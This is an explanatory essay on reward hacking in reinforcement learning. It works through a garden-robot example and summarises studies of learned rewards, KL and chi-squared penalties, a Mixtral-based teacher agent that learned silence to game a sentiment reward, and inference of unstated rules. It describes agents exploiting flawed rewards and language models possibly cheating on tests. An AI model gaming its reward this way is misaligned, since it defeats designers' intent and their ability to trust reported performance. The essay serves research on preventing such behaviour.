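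A shortcut can also spread from one task to another. A robot that learns to cut across one garden's flowers may do the same in a garden where it has always kept to the path, because the same network weights control both choices. The simulator in *SimHack* allows for this. In simplified form, it multiplies the current probability of each behaviour on each task by one number and then adds another. The added number includes the effect of reinforcing a hack on other tasks, and it can raise a probability from zero, which multiplication can't do.

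### Why the reward tends to be wrong there

None of these routes would do harm if the reward were accurate in the bed. But people usually write and check rewards with sensible behaviour in mind. If the garden's observed reward gave the expert's walk a low score, the designer would notice on first comparing the two. The same check would not reveal the missing fine, because it changes no score on a recorded walk.

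A *learned* reward, which a network infers from people's judgements, has a similar weakness. The network fits the situations in its training data and extrapolates elsewhere. Even if its errors are as likely to be too low as too high, an agent optimising the reward will seek out states whose scores are too high and avoid those whose scores are too low. If each of the nine bed cells had an independent error, equally likely to go either way, the probability that at least one was scored too high would be 99.8%.

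*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an output, s is another feature that the training judgements happened to reward, and α is the weight on q. Optimisation can increase the learned reward by raising s while q falls. In the paper's example, training on human preferences lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

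*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment with learned rewards. Agents played nine Atari games without access to the score. A separate network, trained on comparisons between pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, supplied the reward. In most runs a program made the comparisons using the real score, which let the researchers check the learned reward against it. The agent and the reward network normally trained together, with new clips added throughout.

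Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that sharply raised their predicted reward while their game score collapsed. When the comparisons continued during training, clips of an exploit could receive low ratings as soon as the exploit became common. The score still dropped temporarily, but the researchers saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards.

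This is only partly a case of missing expert data. The reward network had learned from clips of an agent's own play, including its mistakes, as well as from clips of an expert's. Some of its errors were in the timing of rewards, which can be wrong in familiar situations. Human judgements also introduced errors. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

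The demonstrations also omitted behaviour that matters for good play. In Breakout, a player can score many points by tunnelling through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball behind it. The human player never did this, and the agents' scores depended greatly on whether they discovered it. Reward optimisation finds useful strategies like tunnelling in the same way as it finds unwanted ones like trampling flowers, and the only difference is whether the designer wants them.

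### How rarely a simplified reward is safe

An observed reward that leaves things out can rarely avoid ranking some policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues show that, if the agent may choose any policy, including ones that randomise, two rewards avoid such reversals only if one of them gives all policies the same return or both rank all policies identically. An observed reward that gives any guidance and never reverses a true preference must therefore match the true ranking completely.

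Randomisation makes the condition this strict. Leaving the kitchen out of the cleaning robot's reward was safe only because the robot either always cleaned a room or never did. At 1 point per room, a robot that always cleans just the attic gets an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time gets an observed reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

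The general proof relies on return being a weighted sum of visit counts. Two different sets of weights define different directions of improvement. If small changes to a policy can shift its visit counts in every direction, some change will raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds if the agent chooses only among policies that are nearly optimal under the observed reward, or among policies that almost always take the same action in each state. It does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is an informative reward that is simpler than the true reward, or differs from it in some other way, and never reverses the true order of the policies.

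The theorem covers any reversal, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It would count a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

Laidlaw and colleagues later adopted a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising a correlated proxy lowers the true return below that of the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. In the garden, a clone that goes straight 1% of the time has a true return of 9.56. Training that raised the rate to 2% would lower the return to 9.12, which is enough to count as hacking.

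### Sudden drops in true reward

The garden robot could go straight from the beginning. In other tasks, a weak agent can't carry out the shortcut, so the flaw in the reward shows only once the agent improves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed rewards in four settings: simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

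In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more observed reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic case, a car had to join a highway. The observed reward was average speed, and the true aim was a short average commuting time. Smaller networks merged the car into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left its own passengers stuck.

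This drop resembles the sudden change in the garden, but that change came from training one agent for longer, while Pan and colleagues compared agents of different sizes. The drop was hard to predict from trends among their smaller agents. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50%. More recent work, such as *SimHack*, tries to forecast the change before training starts.

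Some of the five failures are clearer than others. In the blood sugar case, the observed reward was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. The larger network's treatment was safer and more expensive, which many people would not call a failure. The epidemic case is a failure only if the designer cares about the political cost of early restrictions. The three traffic cases are better evidence, since a traffic planner plainly does not want drivers stuck on a ramp.

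Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the observed and true rewards. It was positive in most cases, including some with hacking, though the merging example above was an exception. Agreement on average therefore gives limited reassurance, because optimisation can lead an agent to the behaviour where the two rewards differ.

### Does training create behaviour or amplify it?

In the amplification calculation, a shortcut that starts with probability zero never appears. If reinforcement learning could only amplify what a policy already does, a designer could look for dangerous shortcuts by sampling the policy before training. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning is limited in this way when it is applied to language models.

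In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model can already do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems with automatically checkable answers. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

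Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one mathematics set. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that training made existing lines of reasoning more frequent, while the model lost some others. Learning from a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, could add new ones.

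*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) states the opposing view in its title. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, often from easy to hard. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the training methods they tested. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, and contrast their results with games such as Go, where reinforcement learning has found new strategies.

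Part of the disagreement is over what counts as already present. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right answer given an astronomical number of attempts, but they rely on correct solutions appearing within 128 or 1,024. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% per attempt has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 attempts, while a one-in-a-billion behaviour would look entirely new if training made it common.

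A series of amplifications can also lead to behaviour the starting policy would almost never produce, even though each stage only amplifies something the robot has just done. The garden has four routes, with observed returns of 10, 12, 14 and 16, each cutting further into the bed than the last. Suppose the clone takes the fourth, straight route once in a million attempts, but each route has a 1% chance of leading to the next by accident. Amplifying the straight route directly would take about 167,000 units. Going through the intermediate routes, with a gain of 2 points each time, would take about 54 units per stage, or 162 for all three stages.

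So amplification is a plausible mechanism at each update, but the starting policy is not a reliable guide to the result. This matters most when partial shortcuts also earn extra reward. If the robot earned nothing extra until it crossed the whole bed, there would be no intermediate stages to reinforce, and the one-in-a-million starting probability would offer real protection against the shortcut.

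Sampling the policy before training and finding no shortcuts is useful but limited evidence, even if training only amplifies shortcuts the policy can already produce. Finding none in 1,024 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a shortcut rate as high as about 0.3%. Starting from that rate, the garden robot would need about 59 units to reach 50%. If training can also build shortcuts in stages, the designer has to keep sampling as the policy changes.

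The starting policy's training data also matters. In a garden robot cloned from expert walks, a shortcut can come only from the robot's own errors and extrapolations. A language model is trained on a vast range of internet text before any expert demonstrations, and that text probably includes descriptions of how to cheat on tests. The model may therefore already be able to take a shortcut that the demonstrations never show.

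## Theory and tests: how far staying close to the expert prevents the shortcut

Training on the observed reward can turn a clone that rarely takes the shortcut into a policy that almost always does. A common safeguard penalizes the agent for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the policy it started from. For the garden robot, the reference policy is the clone of the expert. Chatbot developers use the same safeguard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its answers.

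### The KL penalty

The charge is usually proportional to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the new policy takes route x with probability q(x) and the reference takes it with probability p(x), then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ).

The agent maximises its expected observed return minus β · KL(q ‖ p), where β is the price of moving away.

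Suppose again that the robot chooses only between going straight and going round, and let q and p now stand for the probabilities of going straight. Raising q gains 6 points per unit of probability. It also raises the penalty, at a rate of β times the gap between the new log-odds and the reference's log-odds. Gain and cost balance when the log-odds have risen by 6/β, so at the optimum

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp(6/β).

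The table starts from a clone that goes straight 1% of the time. The last two columns give the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, a second measure of distance.

| Price β | Goes straight | Expected true return | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 1% | 9.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 8.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 17% | 2.6 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 80% | −25.3 | 3.2 | 64 |
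| 0.5 | 99.9% | −34.0 | 4.6 | 99 |

The rate of trampling is very sensitive to β. Halving β from 2 to 1 raises the rate from 17% to 80%. No finite β keeps it at 1%, and even at a β of 8.5 it doubles to 2%. If the reference were the expert itself, p would be zero and the robot would never go straight, whatever the value of β. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the reference is an expert who never takes the shortcut or a clone that hardly ever does.

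### What chi-squared adds

At β = 1 the KL divergence is only 3.2, while the chi-squared divergence is about 64. The chi-squared formula is

χ²(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ).

Both formulas average a function of the ratio q(x)/p(x) over the routes the new policy takes. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio, and chi-squared uses the ratio minus one. The new policy goes straight 80 times as often as the reference, so for that route the logarithm is about 4.4 and the ratio minus one is about 79. If the reference went straight only once in a thousand attempts and the new policy still did so 80% of the time, the KL divergence would be 5.1 and the chi-squared divergence 644.

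KL can also stay small when behaviour changes a lot. Making a 1% behaviour certain gives a KL divergence of log(100), or 4.6 *nats*, the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural. A limit of 5 nats would therefore not restrict the robot's choice here at all.

### The correlated-proxy theorem

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures, or visit frequencies. Their argument rests on two definitions. Write R̃ for the observed reward and R for the true one. J_ref(R̃) and J_ref(R) are their averages over the state–action pairs the reference policy visits, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations over the same pairs. The observed reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if

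r = E_ref[ (R̃ − J_ref(R̃))/σ̃ · (R − J_ref(R))/σ ]

is greater than zero. Such a proxy is *hackable* if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the reference. The reference is a natural threshold because a designer whose trained agent falls below it would have done better to deploy the reference.

In the garden example, suppose every attempt lasts ten steps and a robot that arrives early waits at the goal for no reward. With the 1% clone as the reference, the two rewards differ at only one step of a rare route, and their correlation r is 0.97. The proxy is still hackable despite this high correlation, because the policy with the best observed return has a true return of −34, compared with 9.56 for the clone.

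A learned reward can qualify as a correlated proxy just as easily. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on the reference policy's state–action pairs is at most ε times the variance of the true reward there, its correlation r with the true reward on those pairs is at least 1 − ε. The proof does not limit the learned reward's error on other pairs.

Their main result, Theorem 5.1, is a lower bound on the true improvement of a new policy π:

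[J(π, R) − J_ref(R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J_ref(R̃)] / σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) ) }.

The left side is the improvement in true return, in units of the true reward's standard deviation. The first term in the braces is the improvement in observed return, scaled the same way. The square root is the largest part of that observed improvement that could be illusory. It grows as the correlation weakens and as the new policy's occupancy measure, μ_π, moves away from the reference policy's, μ_ref.

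The proof standardizes both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Subtracting r times the true reward from the observed reward leaves a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The remainder's mean can change when the agent visits state–action pairs at different rates than the reference does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most the square root of the product of the remainder's variance and the chi-squared divergence. Any improvement in the observed reward beyond that bound must come from the true reward.

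This suggests training the agent to maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²).

In the garden, a penalty of this size is about 25 times the gain from going straight more often, so the best choice is to leave that rate at 1%. The bound behind the penalty is cautious. It allows for a loss of up to 156 points of true return for a robot that always goes straight, but the actual loss is about 44.

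The theorem is more reliable for avoiding a worse policy than for finding a better one. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy can raise the bound above zero. An agent that maximised the bound there would not hack the reward, but it would not improve either.

### The condition on new states

Theorem 5.1 applies only if the reference also visits every state–action pair that the new policy visits. The straight route meets this condition when the reference is the 1% clone, because the clone sometimes takes that route. The perfect expert never takes it, so the theorem gives no bound for the straight route when the expert is the reference.

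In this second case, the two rewards correlate perfectly on the expert's walks, so r is 1 and λ is 0. A designer who calculated the recommended penalty from those walks would conclude that the robot needed none. The robot stays out of the bed because of the ban on new state–action pairs, which the designer has to enforce separately.

Rare visits cause a milder version of the same problem. As the clone's crossings become rarer, λ shrinks and the divergence grows, and the two effects cancel if r is known exactly. But the designer has to estimate r from samples. If the 1% clone makes a hundred attempts, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes a crossing, and the estimate of r is then 1. The designer also needs some information about the true reward on those samples, such as a person's ratings, to estimate r.

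### Close in actions, far apart in states

RLHF normally penalises differences in the probabilities of actions, state by state. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in occupancy instead, because small changes in actions can add up. Suppose a reference policy leaves a safe state with probability 0.1% at each step and never returns, while a new policy leaves with probability 0.2%. At each step their actions are almost identical, with a KL divergence of about 0.0004. But after 1,000 steps, the reference policy has left in 63% of runs and the new policy in 86%.

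Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a negative result for f-divergences, a broad family of distance measures that includes KL and chi-squared. For any penalty that increases with an f-divergence between the policy's actions and the reference's, there is an environment where a policy raises the penalised objective but lowers the true return below the reference's. In a less artificial example, their simulated diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each decision stayed close to it in actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

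For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, penalising the distribution of answers is the same as penalising occupancy, because the prompt does not depend on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools, since earlier actions then affect the model's next input.

### Tests in five environments

Occupancy ratios are hard to calculate directly, so the researchers' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates them with a *discriminator*. This network learns to distinguish the new policy's state–action pairs from the reference's. ORPO then subtracts more from the observed reward for pairs that the new policy visits much more often than the reference does.

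They tested it in five environments. The first is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The next three, the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, come from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed rewards, although the glucose task now uses health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the observed one. The fifth is a small chatbot, where a reward network with 70 million parameters gives the observed reward and one with 8 billion gives the "true" reward.

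The table gives the median true return over five random seeds, with higher numbers being better. Glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Training | Tomatoes | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 2.35 | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | 6.33 | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
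| Chi-squared on actions | 6.24 | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on state–action occupancy | 6.86 | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | – |
| Chi-squared on state–action occupancy | 9.17 | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | – |
| Training on the true reward | 8.54 | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | – |

Without a penalty, the agents fell far below the reference in every environment. The researchers had tuned the training to make this happen, so the results measure how bad hacking can be rather than how common it is. With the chi-squared occupancy penalty, the agents beat the reference in all four non-chatbot environments. In glucose and traffic, they achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, they achieved only about 11%, because staying close to the reference prevented most of the possible improvement along with the hacking.

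The advantage of penalising occupancy rather than actions is clearest in glucose, where neither action penalty improved on the reference. In traffic, the action penalties worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalties. A chi-squared penalty on state occupancy alone did worse in traffic, at −2.18, than either action penalty. So it also matters whether an occupancy penalty counts states alone or states together with actions.

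In the tomato task, the penalised agent scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 from training on the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues included as an upper limit. The training run on the true reward must therefore have stopped short of the best possible policy. The penalised agent's reference was a policy trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action added to leave room for improvement, so much of the gain could have come from dropping the random actions. This reference is also a poor stand-in for a careful expert, who would not act at random. In the glucose, traffic and pandemic tasks the references were clones, which makes those results more relevant to learning from demonstrations.

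Every figure in the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which a designer without the true reward could not identify. In traffic, too weak a penalty did much more harm than too strong a one. Cutting the best chi-squared occupancy coefficient to a quarter changed the median from −1.15 to −54.35, close to the result with no penalty. Multiplying it by five gave −1.85, still better than the reference.

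Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model compare the trained chatbots' answers with the reference's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained chatbot won between 52% and 54% of comparisons on all five seeds. With the KL penalty, the median was 51.5%, but the chatbot from one seed won only 12%. This is modest evidence that chi-squared makes a bad run less likely. The improvement over the reference was small with either penalty.

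### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train the agent against an opponent. For any policy, the opponent picks the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the observed reward under the reference. The agent looks for the policy whose worst case is best. With the observed reward scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference, and with x for its average under the new policy, the agent maximises

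r · x − √(1 − r²) · √( χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) − x² ).

The new term, x², removes the part of the change in occupancy that is already reflected in the observed reward. This gives the exact worst case, so the bound is tighter. The difference is slight in the garden, where the largest possible loss for a robot that always goes straight falls from 156 points to 151.

The improved bound has the same condition on new state–action pairs. For pairs the reference never visits, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the opponent can make it arbitrarily low. An agent that fully accounted for this would never enter the flowerbed.

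In practice, the discriminator has to recognise state–action pairs that the reference never visits. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's agents still entered some of these pairs. They attribute this to the discriminator being trained too little, so that it underestimates how unusual the pairs are. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced such visits. More samples improve accuracy slowly, since their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many.

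The researchers report better worst-case returns than ORPO in the same five environments, with competitive true returns. But they excluded from the evaluation any trajectories in which a policy entered pairs the reference never visits, and reported the share of such visits separately. In the garden, that would mean leaving out the crossings. The share of these visits is therefore better evidence about shortcuts than the worst-case scores, which are evidence about misjudged rewards in familiar places. The researchers detected no such visits for any policy in the glucose and pandemic environments, but they acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

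### When the reference is only a model of the expert

A KL penalty can keep an agent close to a well-trained clone, and the clone can be close to the expert, without the agent being close to the expert. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Suppose the expert never goes straight, and both the clone and the agent do so 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the agent from the clone is zero, and that of the expert from the clone is only 0.01. But the divergence of the agent from the expert is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the expert never does.

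Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that could have produced the expert's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight in advance, and discards or downgrades programs as the data contradict them. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the agent's utility function, E an event that has never happened before, v any target below the highest achievable expected utility, and ξ(h) the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. Theorem 1 shows that once E happens, some policy π achieves more than v while

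KL(π ‖ imitator) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) ] / log 2.

Here d is a constant, and the KL divergence is the total over the rest of the period in which the agent acts. The expected utility comes from the same Bayesian model's predictions of the environment. The right-hand side does not depend on whether the expert would ever behave this way.

The idea of the proof fits the garden. Suppose all the recordings come from dry days.

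1. For every program that imitates the gardener, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until the first rain and then pursues the highest observed reward.
2. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight (2⁻²⁰).
3. On dry days the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of dry-day data changes their relative weights.
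4. When it rains, the imitator therefore still gives about a millionth of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that adopts this behaviour pays a KL cost of at most about 14 nats, once, and can then go straight through the flowers for as long as it likes.

More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before. Once the recordings include rain, the agent has to wait for snow, or for rain on a Tuesday. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A KL limit tight enough to be safe can therefore loosen only extremely slowly as the data grow.

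Other distances are not necessarily better than KL. A limit on total variation, which measures how much probability moves from one behaviour to another, would let the agent shift a little probability onto the straight route even with the perfect expert as its reference. KL and chi-squared limits both rule out any behaviour to which the reference gives zero probability, but chi-squared penalises large shifts towards rare behaviour much more heavily. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain gives a KL divergence of 14 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. This suggests that a chi-squared limit would prevent the shortcut better in this particular construction, though the imitator would still have failed to learn that the gardener avoids flowers in the rain.

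### A teacher that stops talking

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model from Mistral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A small separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent's reference policy was also Mixtral. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

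The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty. The agent ignored a low penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, and it learned nothing under a high one. So they built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They completed three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

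When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns. Once the conversation had a pattern of silence, Mixtral predicted more silence, so further empty turns added little more. With 10 nats, the agent changed in the same way but less completely.

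In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average KL divergence per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

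A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain any behaviour with a probability above about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers would respond to remarks like the student's with repeated silence in even one in 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from human teachers than from the model of them, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. The experiment also does not test the whole theorem. In the theory, behaviour that maximises reward is simple because a short program can search for it, whereas silence is simple for other reasons and happened to score well. They say that Mixtral and their training were too weak to confirm the theory directly. The runs do show that an agent can find a simple behaviour its reference rarely produces and make it common while keeping the KL divergence modest.

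### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the expert's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the gardener goes straight 1% of the time under one explanation and never under another, the imitator never goes straight and goes round 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, it asks the gardener what to do.

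If the true description of the expert is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the expert, which an ordinary clone does not guarantee. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the designer makes the set large enough. Requests for help become rare in the long run, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

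This imitator has considerable drawbacks. It needs an expert available to answer its questions, as the DAgger algorithm does. When the explanations disagree completely, every action has probability zero and the agent can only ask the expert. Nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues have no experimental results for it. A group of separately trained clones might approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

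### Clones that are certain without data

The Bayesian imitator keeps many possibilities open in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found the opposite in cloned neural networks. They studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint. For each state, the clone outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean and a variance. The variance should be larger in states far from the demonstrations, where the clone has no data, but it shrank almost to zero there and kept shrinking as training continued.

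A KL penalty then becomes extreme. Besides other terms, the KL divergence between two normal distributions contains

(difference between their averages)² / (2 · reference variance).

When the averages differ by 0.1, this term is 0.5 if the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 if it is 0.01. The penalty pulls the agent very strongly towards the clone's average action in exactly the states where the clone has no evidence for that action. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradients used in training grow without limit as the variance approaches zero. In their experiments, smaller variances slowed or stopped learning.

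The researchers replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose variance rises away from the data. To isolate the effect of variance, they compared reference policies that had the same average actions but different variances. The task was to open a door with a simulated hand. Following the average actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents trained with variances from ordinary networks, including groups of networks, succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. Agents trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded close to 100% of the time. Keeping the networks' variance above a minimum did not solve the problem.

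### How these results fit together

The two accounts of clones conflict only if every clone extrapolates in the same way. Suppose a clone in the garden steps into the bed in 1% of attempts. Entering deliberately then adds 4.6 nats to the new agent's divergence from the clone. The straight route takes three more steps to the right from inside the bed, and how much they add depends on what the clone happens to do in cells absent from its training data.

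| Clone's action inside the bed | KL cost of the three steps |
|---|---|
| All four actions equally likely | 4.2 nats |
| Right, with probability 99.9% | 0.003 nats |
| Back, with probability 99.9%, and right with 0.1% | 20.7 nats |

An evenly spread clone, like the Bayesian imitator, penalizes the shortcut moderately, so a generous budget can still allow it. A clone with collapsed variance may penalize the shortcut very little or very heavily, and the designer has no reason to expect the more helpful outcome. In the second row, the penalty would even discourage a robot already in the bed from turning back.

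Rudner and colleagues' remedy, a high variance away from the demonstrations, leaves the agent free to explore there. This helps when the reward is simply whether the door opened, but if the reward omits a rule, the agent has freedom where the omission is most likely to matter. Their Gaussian process and the pessimistic imitator both detect a lack of data, but the Gaussian process then permits exploration, while the imitator calls for help.

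Laidlaw and colleagues' encouraging results are consistent with Cohen and colleagues' warning. Theorem 5.1 limits how far the true return can fall below that of a given reference policy, while Cohen and colleagues ask whether a reference policy learned from the expert is as restrained as the expert. If the expert never tramples but its clone does so at a 1% rate, a chi-squared occupancy penalty can keep the robot near the clone's rate but cannot bring that rate down to zero.

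A penalty for leaving the expert's states is also a crude substitute for the missing rule, because it would keep the robot off a harmless extra row of lawn as firmly as off the flowers. To allow the extra row but still forbid the flowers, the designer needs some evidence of why the expert avoided each.

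## Inference: when an expert's avoidance reveals a rule

The expert in the garden never steps on the flowers, and would also avoid an extra row of lawn if one were added at the top. The observed reward helps distinguish the two cases. Walking along the lawn takes two more steps than the path and loses 2 points, so an expert who wants a high return has no reason to go there. Cutting across the flower bed gains 6 points, so an expert who never takes this shortcut probably has a reason that the reward omits, such as a rule.

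This argument assumes that the expert could have crossed the bed, knew it was possible and wanted the points.

### A calculation in the garden

Suppose the expert chooses only between going straight, worth 16, and going round, worth 10. An expert free of any rule picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(return/6), and so goes round with probability

exp(10/6) / (exp(10/6) + exp(16/6)) = 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

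If a rule forbids crossing the bed, the expert always walks around it. Each recorded walk around the bed is 3.7 times as likely with such a rule as without one, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 3.7. The table is for a designer who initially thinks such a rule is 10% likely.

| Walks round the bed | Probability that a rule forbids the bed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 29% |
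| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | Above 99.99% |

With all four of the garden's routes available, an expert not bound by a rule would go round only 14% of the time, and seeing the expert go round on three walks would put the probability of a rule at 97.5%. But the calculation treats each walk as a separate decision. Ten walks by a gardener who chose a route years ago and now follows it out of habit provide much less evidence than ten separate decisions would.

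The result also depends on the 6 in exp(return/6), which sets how noisy the expert's choices are. Suppose the designer already knows about the flowers but is unsure whether a rule forbids the lawn. With the 6, an expert with no rule against the lawn would choose it (worth 8) over the path (worth 10) 42% of the time, so ten walks that avoid the lawn raise the probability of a rule from 10% to 96%. If choices follow exp(return) instead, that expert would choose the lawn only 12% of the time, and the same ten walks raise the probability only to 28%. A designer who underestimates the expert's skill can therefore infer rules that do not exist.

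### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They credit the basic idea to Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), who sampled routes that beat the demonstrations and inferred that something along them was off limits. That left open which of the possible constraints was the most plausible. Scobee and Sastry rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. With the noise level absorbed into the return R, a constraint C gives a demonstrated route ξ the probability

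P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over all the routes that C allows. A constraint that rules out no demonstrated route leaves the numerator alone and shrinks Z(C). The best constraint therefore removes as many as possible of the routes a free expert would probably have taken, without removing any the expert did take.

The algorithm adds one constraint at a time. If the garden had only its four routes, it would run as follows.

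1. Forbidding a flower cell on the straight route raises the probability of the expert's walk from 14% to 23%.
2. Forbidding a cell in the row above raises it to 42%.
3. Forbidding a cell in the third row raises it to 100%, and no further constraint can improve the fit.

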